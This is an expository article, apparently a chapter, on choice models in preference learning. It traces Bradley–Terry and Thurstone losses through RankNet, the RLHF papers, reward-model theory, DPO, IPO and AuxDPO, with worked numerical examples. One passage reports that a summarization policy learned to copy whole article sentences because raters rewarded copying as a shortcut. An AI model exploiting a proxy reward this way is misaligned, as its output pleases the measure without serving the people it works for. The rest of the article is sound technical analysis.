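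*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a system for ordering web pages by relevance to a search query. They ran two pages through the same neural network and applied the logistic loss to the difference between the outputs. Microsoft's retrospective, *RankNet*, describes the system as the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company shipped for web search.

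Burges and colleagues did not think of RankNet's formula as the Bradley–Terry model. They considered Bradley and Terry's assumption of underlying worths too restrictive, since no set of worths makes A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. But finite network outputs can't produce certainty either; like worths, they can only approach it. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) calls RankNet's formula the Bradley–Terry model.

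The normal and logistic links make nearly the same predictions, but they produce different updates when a judgment contradicts a large score gap. If the rejected response is 5 points ahead, the logistic loss multiplies the update by 0.99, and this factor never exceeds 1. With normal noise of unit variance, the factor is 2.7 at 5 points and 5.1 at 10 points, and it keeps growing with the gap. One careless judgment can therefore disturb a Thurstone reward model much more. Burges and colleagues made a similar argument for preferring their loss, which grows only linearly for large gaps, to a quadratic one.

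### From video clips to chatbots, 2017 to 2022

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the logistic loss to train simulated robots and Atari players. People can recognize a backflip, but a formula that rewards one is hard to write. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which was better, usually within five seconds. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of those rewards. Teaching a backflip took about an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues credited their model to Bradley and Terry and described it as a special case of Luce's choice rule.

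They also changed it. People make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, they argued, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under Bradley–Terry the error rate falls to zero as the gap grows. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

$$P(\text{verdict})=0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$$

No verdict can then have a probability below 5% or above 95%. When the reward model scores the losing option 5 points higher than the winner, the factor that multiplies the training update falls from 0.99 to 0.11, and at 8 points it is below 0.01. Training in effect treats a very surprising verdict as a slip. The published losses of the three language-model projects that followed at OpenAI contain no such allowance.

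Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text, using a version of GPT-2. In early experiments they asked people for absolute scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. Since reading the prompt takes time, they showed raters four responses to each prompt and asked for the best. If the rater chooses response $b$, the loss is

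$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

The printed formula omits the minus sign. The loss uses Luce's formula for a menu of four, so unlike the pairwise loss, it depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which can fail when responses are similar.

The choices were also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on only about 60% of the four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, and with the hired raters on 38% to 46%. Matching a style took only 5,000 choices, but 60,000 choices about summaries produced a policy that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some raters seem to have looked for it as a quick check of accuracy. A reward model fitted to their choices would learn the same shortcut.

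In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to pairwise comparisons and published the loss in its now standard form, crediting earlier work on learning to rank. They took a language model already trained to write summaries and added a linear layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They also supervised their raters much more closely. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

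*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the method from summaries to many kinds of requests. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the developers applied the pairwise loss to every pair. When they first shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response from a ranking of nine took part in eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. This also took much less compute, since the network processed each response only once.

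Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent judgments, although they depend on one another. In the earlier example with weights of 9, 3 and 1, three independent judgments would form a cycle 11% of the time, while a ranking never can. The scores can still be correct if people rank by repeated choice, picking a favorite by Luce's formula and then a favorite from the rest (the Plackett–Luce model), because each pair then follows Bradley–Terry exactly. But 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons.

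InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. If two labelers' verdicts on a pair of responses are independent draws with the same probability, even a perfect model would predict a verdict correctly at most 84% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the verdicts of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the labelers' preferences had much in common, though there were only about 40 of them and they had all passed the same screening test.

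| Source | Form of judgment | Loss | How the authors set the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Better of two clips | Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | Mean 0, constant standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Luce | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Bradley–Terry | Human-written summaries average 0 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranking of four to nine responses | Bradley–Terry on every pair | Labelers' own answers average 0 |

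### When raters compare most responses only once

Bradley's tasters compared four versions of one product 372 times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models, also compare a small number of items many times. In one arena, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward-model data, by contrast, typically contain only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, with each response appearing once, whereas estimating $N$ free scores requires on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that means roughly a million comparisons are needed and only 50,000 are available.

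A reward model scores every response using the same set of features, as in McFadden's model. If the score is a weighted sum of these features, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, the features come from a language model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response.

Sun and colleagues proved that this can work. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, that annotators follow Bradley–Terry, and that very lopsided comparisons are rare. They also assume a network of suitable size and a training procedure that comes close to the lowest possible loss. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the predicted preference probabilities then shrinks to zero. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, it does so at a rate of

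$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true reward, and a larger $\alpha$ means that lopsided comparisons are rarer. Differences between rewards converge as well, though the bound is much looser where one response nearly always wins.

The expression above shrinks much more slowly when the dimension $d$ is large. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, a million comparisons reduce it to 0.02 in 10 dimensions, but only to 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in Llama 3 8B. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in principle, but it can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are often enough in practice. The differences that raters care about probably occupy far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

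The assumption about annotators is also stronger than it looks. In Sun and colleagues' version, each response has one true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair. Their simplest derivation of Bradley–Terry assumes that these biases are independent from one response to the next. An annotator who likes short answers violates this assumption, because the same bias applies to every short answer.

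### Does a reward model need Bradley–Terry?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and doesn't need accurate probabilities. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has this property.

This is clearly right for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a developer generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, but less clearly right for RLHF with a KL penalty, which maximizes an average. Suppose one policy always writes responses worth 1, while a less reliable policy writes responses worth 0 and 1.8 equally often. The reliable policy has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. Replacing each reward with its exponential preserves the order of the responses, but the averages become 2.72 for the reliable policy and 3.52 for the other. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter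 whenever training weighs a gain on some responses against a loss on others or against the KL penalty.

Annotators' labels are noisy, so Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that reproduces the labels well enough will mostly recover the true order. Their condition requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, which, by the estimate above, no model could have done on InstructGPT's data.

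One proposed alternative to Bradley–Terry is ordinary classification. Each comparison yields two separate training examples, one response labeled "won" and one labeled "lost". Any off-the-shelf classifier can then learn to predict the label from a single response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response wins across whatever responses it is compared with, whereas Bradley–Terry takes into account the particular opponent in each comparison.

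The full version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), compares Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. The runs covered six language models, two of Anthropic's datasets (on helpfulness and harmlessness), between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, and label error rates from 5% to 38%. Sun and colleagues measured how much each reward model improved the responses when it picked the best of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

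The labels came from simulated annotators, with an existing reward model serving as the true utility and errors following the logistic curve. The labels therefore followed Bradley–Terry exactly, yet the Bradley–Terry model still did worse in most conditions. False assumptions about the annotators can't explain this result, so it must have come from how well each method learned from limited, noisy data, at least for the small networks and decision trees that Sun and colleagues trained on fixed embeddings. The runs can't show how well either method works when raters disagree, because the simulation had a single utility.

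The same reservation also applies to their finding that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was greatest when the responses to a single prompt were of similar quality, since simulated annotators often get such pairs wrong. But the simulation assigns every response a utility on one scale, even a poem and a bug fix, and a human rater may not judge consistently which of those is better.

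### Margins, ties and centering

Developers can modify the loss in several ways. When raters also record how strongly they prefer the winner, a developer can subtract a margin $m$ from the gap, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$. The winner then has to be further ahead before the updates fade. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) lists two other losses from web search alongside RankNet's. One is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-\Delta\}$, which stops updates once the winner is 1 point ahead. The other is a quadratic loss, $(1-\Delta)^2$.

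These choices determine what a score means. Suppose a developer has unlimited verdicts on one pair of responses, and raters prefer one of them 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The table gives the score gap that minimizes each loss in each case.

| Loss | 60% prefer it | 75% prefer it | 90% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Normal (Case V, unit noise) | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.81 |
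| Logistic with a margin of 1 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.10 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

All five put the responses in the right order. The hinge loss preserves only that order, so it gives a narrow preference the same score gap as an overwhelming one. With a margin, the score gap no longer equals the log-odds of a preference, and the two win probabilities don't sum to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win with probability 27%, and the remaining 46% can be read as the probability of a tie.

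The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater couldn't compare. The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. Burges and colleagues tested the same treatment on artificial data. Adding ties enlarged the training set by about a fifth but changed the test results by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ties among chatbot answers could be more informative, since they may show that a difference in length or style doesn't matter to raters.

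Centering is the least controversial modification. The pairwise loss doesn't determine the level of the scores, so all four projects from 2017 to 2022 shifted them to make an average zero before or during reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

Rescaling the rewards, however, does change the trained policy, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Noisier raters produce smaller fitted reward gaps, so if two groups have the same preferences but one is more careless, a policy trained on the careless group's reward model will stay closer to the reference policy. Standardizing the variance of the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, reduces this dependence on the raters' noise.

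### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Some rewards now need no choice model. If a program can check the answer to a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code with tests, developers can reward the policy for passing the check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) links the growing interest in these rewards to progress in reasoning models, but notes that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences.

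For such preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss was still highly competitive. Liu and colleagues used this loss alone to train eight Skywork reward models of at most 8 billion parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks. Their best model averaged 88.6, against 73.8 for the strongest earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, and 70.4 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Reasoning models did better on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting, while the best Skywork model scored 83.4.

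Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the data. About 290,000 of their curated pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs hardly helped. They also compared several reward models built on Gemma 2 27B and found that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. They caution that this comparison covers only one family of models, but it gives little reason to expect much from adjusting the loss.

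However, the curation changes what the scores represent. People helped to label only the first million or so pairs. For the rest, language models and earlier reward models checked the existing labels, kept those that passed and replaced some of the others. This probably removes many of the pairs on which people would have disagreed. The fitted score gaps then partly reflect how strict the filter was, and they can no longer be read as log-odds of human choices.

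Generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two responses before naming the better one, are the main alternative for tasks that a program can't check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream way to train them as reinforcement learning on preference labels, with a reward of 1 when the model's verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. This method still uses pairwise comparisons, but not the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The model maximizes its expected reward by always naming the majority's favorite, whether the majority is 60% or 90%, so this reward, like the hinge loss, doesn't train it to learn how strong a preference is.

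Rewarding correct verdicts also doesn't guarantee good reasons, because a judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right by luck. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from one 7-billion-parameter judge. Their judges became more accurate when they also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict this reward where none were available. Like a conventional reward model, the second model returns a single number, but it learns from numerical targets with a squared-error loss and involves no model of choice.

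## How direct preference optimization uses the choice model

RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains a policy to earn high reward under a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges these two steps. The second step has an exact mathematical solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model or generating new responses during training.

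### From reward to policy and back

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, whose strength is $\beta$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm combines the two sums:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

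The denominator would be a policy itself if its values added up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to maximize is now $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

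If responses A, B and C have weights of 9, 3 and 1, their rewards are $\ln 9$, $\ln 3$ and 0. Suppose the reference policy generates them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies these percentages by the weights and rescales them to 56%, 28% and 16%. With $\beta=2$, it multiplies them by the square roots of the weights, which gives 37%, 32% and 31% after rescaling. If the reference policy were uniform and $\beta$ were 1, the optimal policy would generate each response as often as raters would choose it under Luce's formula.

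A developer can't use this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every response. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. In the example with $\beta=1$, training multiplies the probability of A by 2.81 and that of B by 0.94. The ratio of these factors is 3, equal to the odds that raters prefer A to B.

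Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $h_\theta$ for the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the winner against the loser:

$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The DPO loss for one comparison is then

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$$

The DPO loss is the loss of an ordinary reward model, except that the score of a response is its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the update is proportional to the probability of the opposite verdict under the implicit rewards, so surprising verdicts produce larger updates, as they do with a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

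"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that writing the reward in terms of the policy loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy.

The same substitution works for full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model of repeated choice. If $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and a rater ranks $K$ responses $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$, the loss is

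$$-\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels because it would multiply the numerator and every term in the denominator of each fraction. This is the ordinary DPO loss when there are two responses, but with more than two it also relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

In early tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from RLHF with the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization.

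### What the loss requires of the policy

In RLHF, Bradley–Terry is an assumption about raters, and fitting it produces scores that a developer can inspect, rescale or combine with other rewards before training the policy. In DPO it is also an assumption about the policy, because the rate at which raters agree determines how far the policy's probabilities should move. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the policy's odds of A against B by $3^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 3 when $\beta=1$ and 59,049 when $\beta=0.1$. Small changes to each token (a word or part of a word) can produce the larger factor, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 200-token response, raising each token's probability by just under 6% would be enough.

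The loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore measure DPO by contextual preference accuracy, which is how often training has shifted the policy's odds towards the response that raters prefer. They caution that a high value doesn't establish that the policy's responses have improved. Suppose raters prefer A to B, and the reference policy writes A 1% of the time and B 20% of the time. Tripling the odds of A relative to B, from 1:20 to 3:20, counts as a success even though the policy still writes B almost seven times as often as A.

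### When one response always wins

If A beats B every time, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes their scores apart without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as the preference becomes more one-sided.

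The recorded judgments for a pair are often unanimous even when raters as a whole disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer A to B and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose A about half the time. Most preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference rate for each pair is either 0% or 100%.

In theory, RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because regularization makes reward models underfit, so their scores stay finite and the policy stays close to the reference. DPO has no reward model and loses this protection, though a developer can still stop training early. Shared parameters also help, because widening the score gap for one pair often worsens the network's fit to other pairs.

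"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" starts from a more general objective. An increasing function $\Psi$ is applied to the probability that a response beats another response from the dataset, and the result is averaged over those other responses. The policy maximizes this average minus the KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, this is the RLHF objective. The log-odds rise by 0.41 when a win rate goes from 50% to 60%, but by 2.31 when it goes from 99% to 99.9%, so the objective rewards near-certain wins very heavily.

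Identity preference optimization (IPO) leaves the win probability as it is. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against the responses in the dataset, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Two average win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the penalty always keeps some hold on the policy. IPO also needs no reward model. Provided the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, minimizing the following loss gives the same policy:

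$$\left(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This is the quadratic loss from web search, applied to the policy's log-odds. The table shows how often the optimal policy generates A when there are only two responses and the reference policy generates each half the time.

| Raters who prefer A | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=10$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ | IPO, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
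| 90% | 90% | 55% | 60% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

Under DPO with a strong penalty, the last percentage point of agreement matters more than all the others together. IPO hardly responds to it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this by training on three responses, with each pair compared once and one response beating both others. DPO ended up producing only that response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They did not test language models. A drawback of IPO is that its reward depends on which other responses are in the dataset, so adding many weak responses that B beats easily but A does not would raise B's reward relative to A's.

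### What β controls

The derivation treats $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, but it also contains an assumption about the raters. The usual form of Bradley–Terry sets the size of their noise to 1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the noise scale explicitly as $s$, so that raters choose the winner with probability $\sigma((r_w-r_l)/s)$. If the KL penalty has strength $\lambda$, the reward gap equals $\lambda h$, and the probability becomes

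$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,h\right)$$

The $\beta$ in the DPO loss is therefore $\lambda/s$. A value of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 0.2 and a noise scale of 2. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they don't determine the unit of utility. If a developer switches to raters who have the same preferences but twice the noise, the developer must halve $\beta$ to keep the same balance between utility and KL.

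In practice $\beta$ also affects the speed of training. The derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which equals $-\beta/2$ at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. A small $\beta$ is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference, but it also shrinks every update. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as lowering the learning rate.

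Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with several values of $\beta$ and a fixed learning rate. With $\beta=0.01$, the final KL divergence was 0.54 per token. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.002 raised the divergence to 0.83, as expected under the usual interpretation. Reducing $\beta$ much further left the policy close to its starting point, because the updates were too weak. Common optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust the size of each step, partly offset this effect, except at very small $\beta$.

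The loss depends only on the product $\beta h$, so a policy with half the $\beta$ and twice the shift in log-odds has exactly the same loss. Two runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, used $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.02, with learning rates chosen to compensate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their win rates on a standard test of instruction following differed by about 14 percentage points. Comparing losses is therefore an unreliable way to choose $\beta$.

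Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta h_\theta}}{2}$$

The best policy stays the same, but the first update no longer depends on $\beta$, and runs with different shifts have visibly different losses. The new loss isn't meant to beat a well-tuned DPO run, and eight paired runs with matched learning rates showed no significant difference between the two. The coupling also occurs with Thurstone's normal curve, where the DPO loss has the same factor of $\beta$ in its gradient.

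### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that Bradley–Terry describes the raters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the two methods agree even when it doesn't. DPO's loss is the reward model's loss in different variables, so minimizing either one leads to the same scores, right or wrong. The agreement depends on other conditions:

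- The policy can take any form, and so can the reward model.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The comparisons meet Ford's condition (a chain of wins leads from any response to any other), so the loss has a single finite minimum apart from the constant for each prompt.
- Both methods use the same comparisons and the same penalty, and training reaches the optimum.

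If these conditions hold, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy even when Bradley–Terry is false, although the false assumption distorts that policy. The two methods can differ if any of the conditions fails, even when Bradley–Terry is true.

Every real dataset leaves out some possible responses. For those responses, the result depends on how a reward model or a policy generalizes, and the two may generalize differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports a theorem by Song and colleagues that, to guarantee the best policy, DPO needs data covering the responses of every policy under consideration, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy. Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because the policy generates new responses during training and receives scores for them.

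Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They argue that the methods optimize different objectives unless the RLHF policy writes each preferred response more often than the rejected one. This requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The example reference policy, which writes A 1% of the time and B 20% of the time, violates the condition when $\beta=1$, because $\log(1/20)$ is $-3.0$ and the right side is $-1.1$. But by Yang and colleagues' formulas, RLHF and DPO then have the same optimum, with odds of 3 to 20 for A against B. Violating the inequality means that this shared optimum still favors the worse response, not that the two methods have different optima. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that pushes the preferred response ahead. This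 may well be useful to a developer who starts from a poor reference policy, but it also takes the policy further from the reference than ordinary RLHF would.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Language models never meet the condition that the policy can take any form, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the case where Bradley–Terry is exactly true and data are unlimited, but no policy in the available class has implicit rewards that match the true ones.

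DPO then picks the closest available match. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$, $p_{ab}$ the true preference probability, and $\hat p_{ab}$ the one implied by the policy. DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\hat p_{ab}\big)$$

where each KL term measures the mismatch for one pair. When a perfect match exists, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the counts decide which pairs the policy gets wrong.

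Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which this makes the policy worse. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and generates them with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. The reference policy, at $\theta=0$, generates each a third of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C and raises $\theta$, which makes the best response, B, less likely. The table shows the results for $\beta=1$, with RLHF using the true rewards.

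| Training | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons B with C | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 |
| RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

RLHF with an accurate reward can't reduce the average reward below the reference policy's, because staying at the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty. DPO has no such guarantee. The choice of pairs can also make DPO move too far from the reference policy. When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO gets more reward than RLHF, but not enough to justify the larger penalty. Better coverage would not fix this, since the reference policy in this example already produces every response equally often.

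A language model has billions of parameters, so it is much less constrained than this toy policy. The example proves only that the failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis also applies to large values of $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers towards combinations that wouldn't change the policy RLHF finds when $\beta$ is large. In the example, an equal bonus for A and B meets this condition, because the policy can't raise the probabilities of both together. A bonus of 1.5 for each accounts for part of the true rewards and leaves $-0.5$, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express. AuxDPO then raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, whichever pairs are most common in the data.

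Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The original model answered 25.4% of questions correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. On law questions, DPO reduced accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains are large, but they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification, because AuxDPO adds two free numbers for every comparison, and these could help in other ways, such as by absorbing mistaken labels.

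Limited flexibility also weakens the link between a low loss and a correct ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider responses so similar that a network must give them nearly equal scores. If the scores can't differ by more than 0.01, the lowest possible logistic loss on a pair where everyone prefers the same response is 0.688. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, only slightly higher, but does not rank the preferred response first. A nearly minimal loss therefore does not guarantee few ranking errors for every distribution of pairs.

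Wills and colleagues do give such a guarantee, but it compares the policy with the best predictor of any kind. If the policy's loss is within 0.005 of that predictor's, its contextual preference accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the maximum. For the near-identical pair, the best predictor has a loss of zero, so the guarantee does not apply to a network with a loss of 0.688.

Misranking two responses that mean nearly the same thing usually does little harm, so Mohri and Zhong add a margin to the loss that grows with the difference in meaning. Training then requires a clear gap between two responses only when their meanings differ substantially. Their version of DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. They also prove that, for models of limited capacity, squared losses like IPO's have better guarantees than the logistic loss.

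### When the link or the choice model is wrong

A more flexible policy doesn't help if the logistic curve is wrong. If 10% of verdicts are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for video clips, a true reward gap of 1 produces a 71% preference and a gap of 6 produces 95%. DPO with the ordinary logistic link estimates these gaps as 0.89 and 2.90, so the ratio between them falls from 6 to about 3.3. The responses stay in the right order, but the policy gives large improvements too little weight relative to small ones.

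Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, removes the need to choose a link. Raters still respond to a difference in rewards, but through an unknown increasing curve. If the best policy belongs to the class under training, the probability that raters prefer one response depends only on how much that policy has shifted the log-odds between the two:

$$P(y_1\succ y_0)=\Psi(h),\qquad \Psi(h)=\Phi(\beta h)$$

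where $\Phi$ is the raters' true link function. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because one number, $h$, carries everything that matters about the prompt and the two responses. The penalty strength has disappeared into the unknown curve. The comparisons therefore can't determine how far the policy should move, and the developer sets this separately by fixing a limit on the divergence from the reference.

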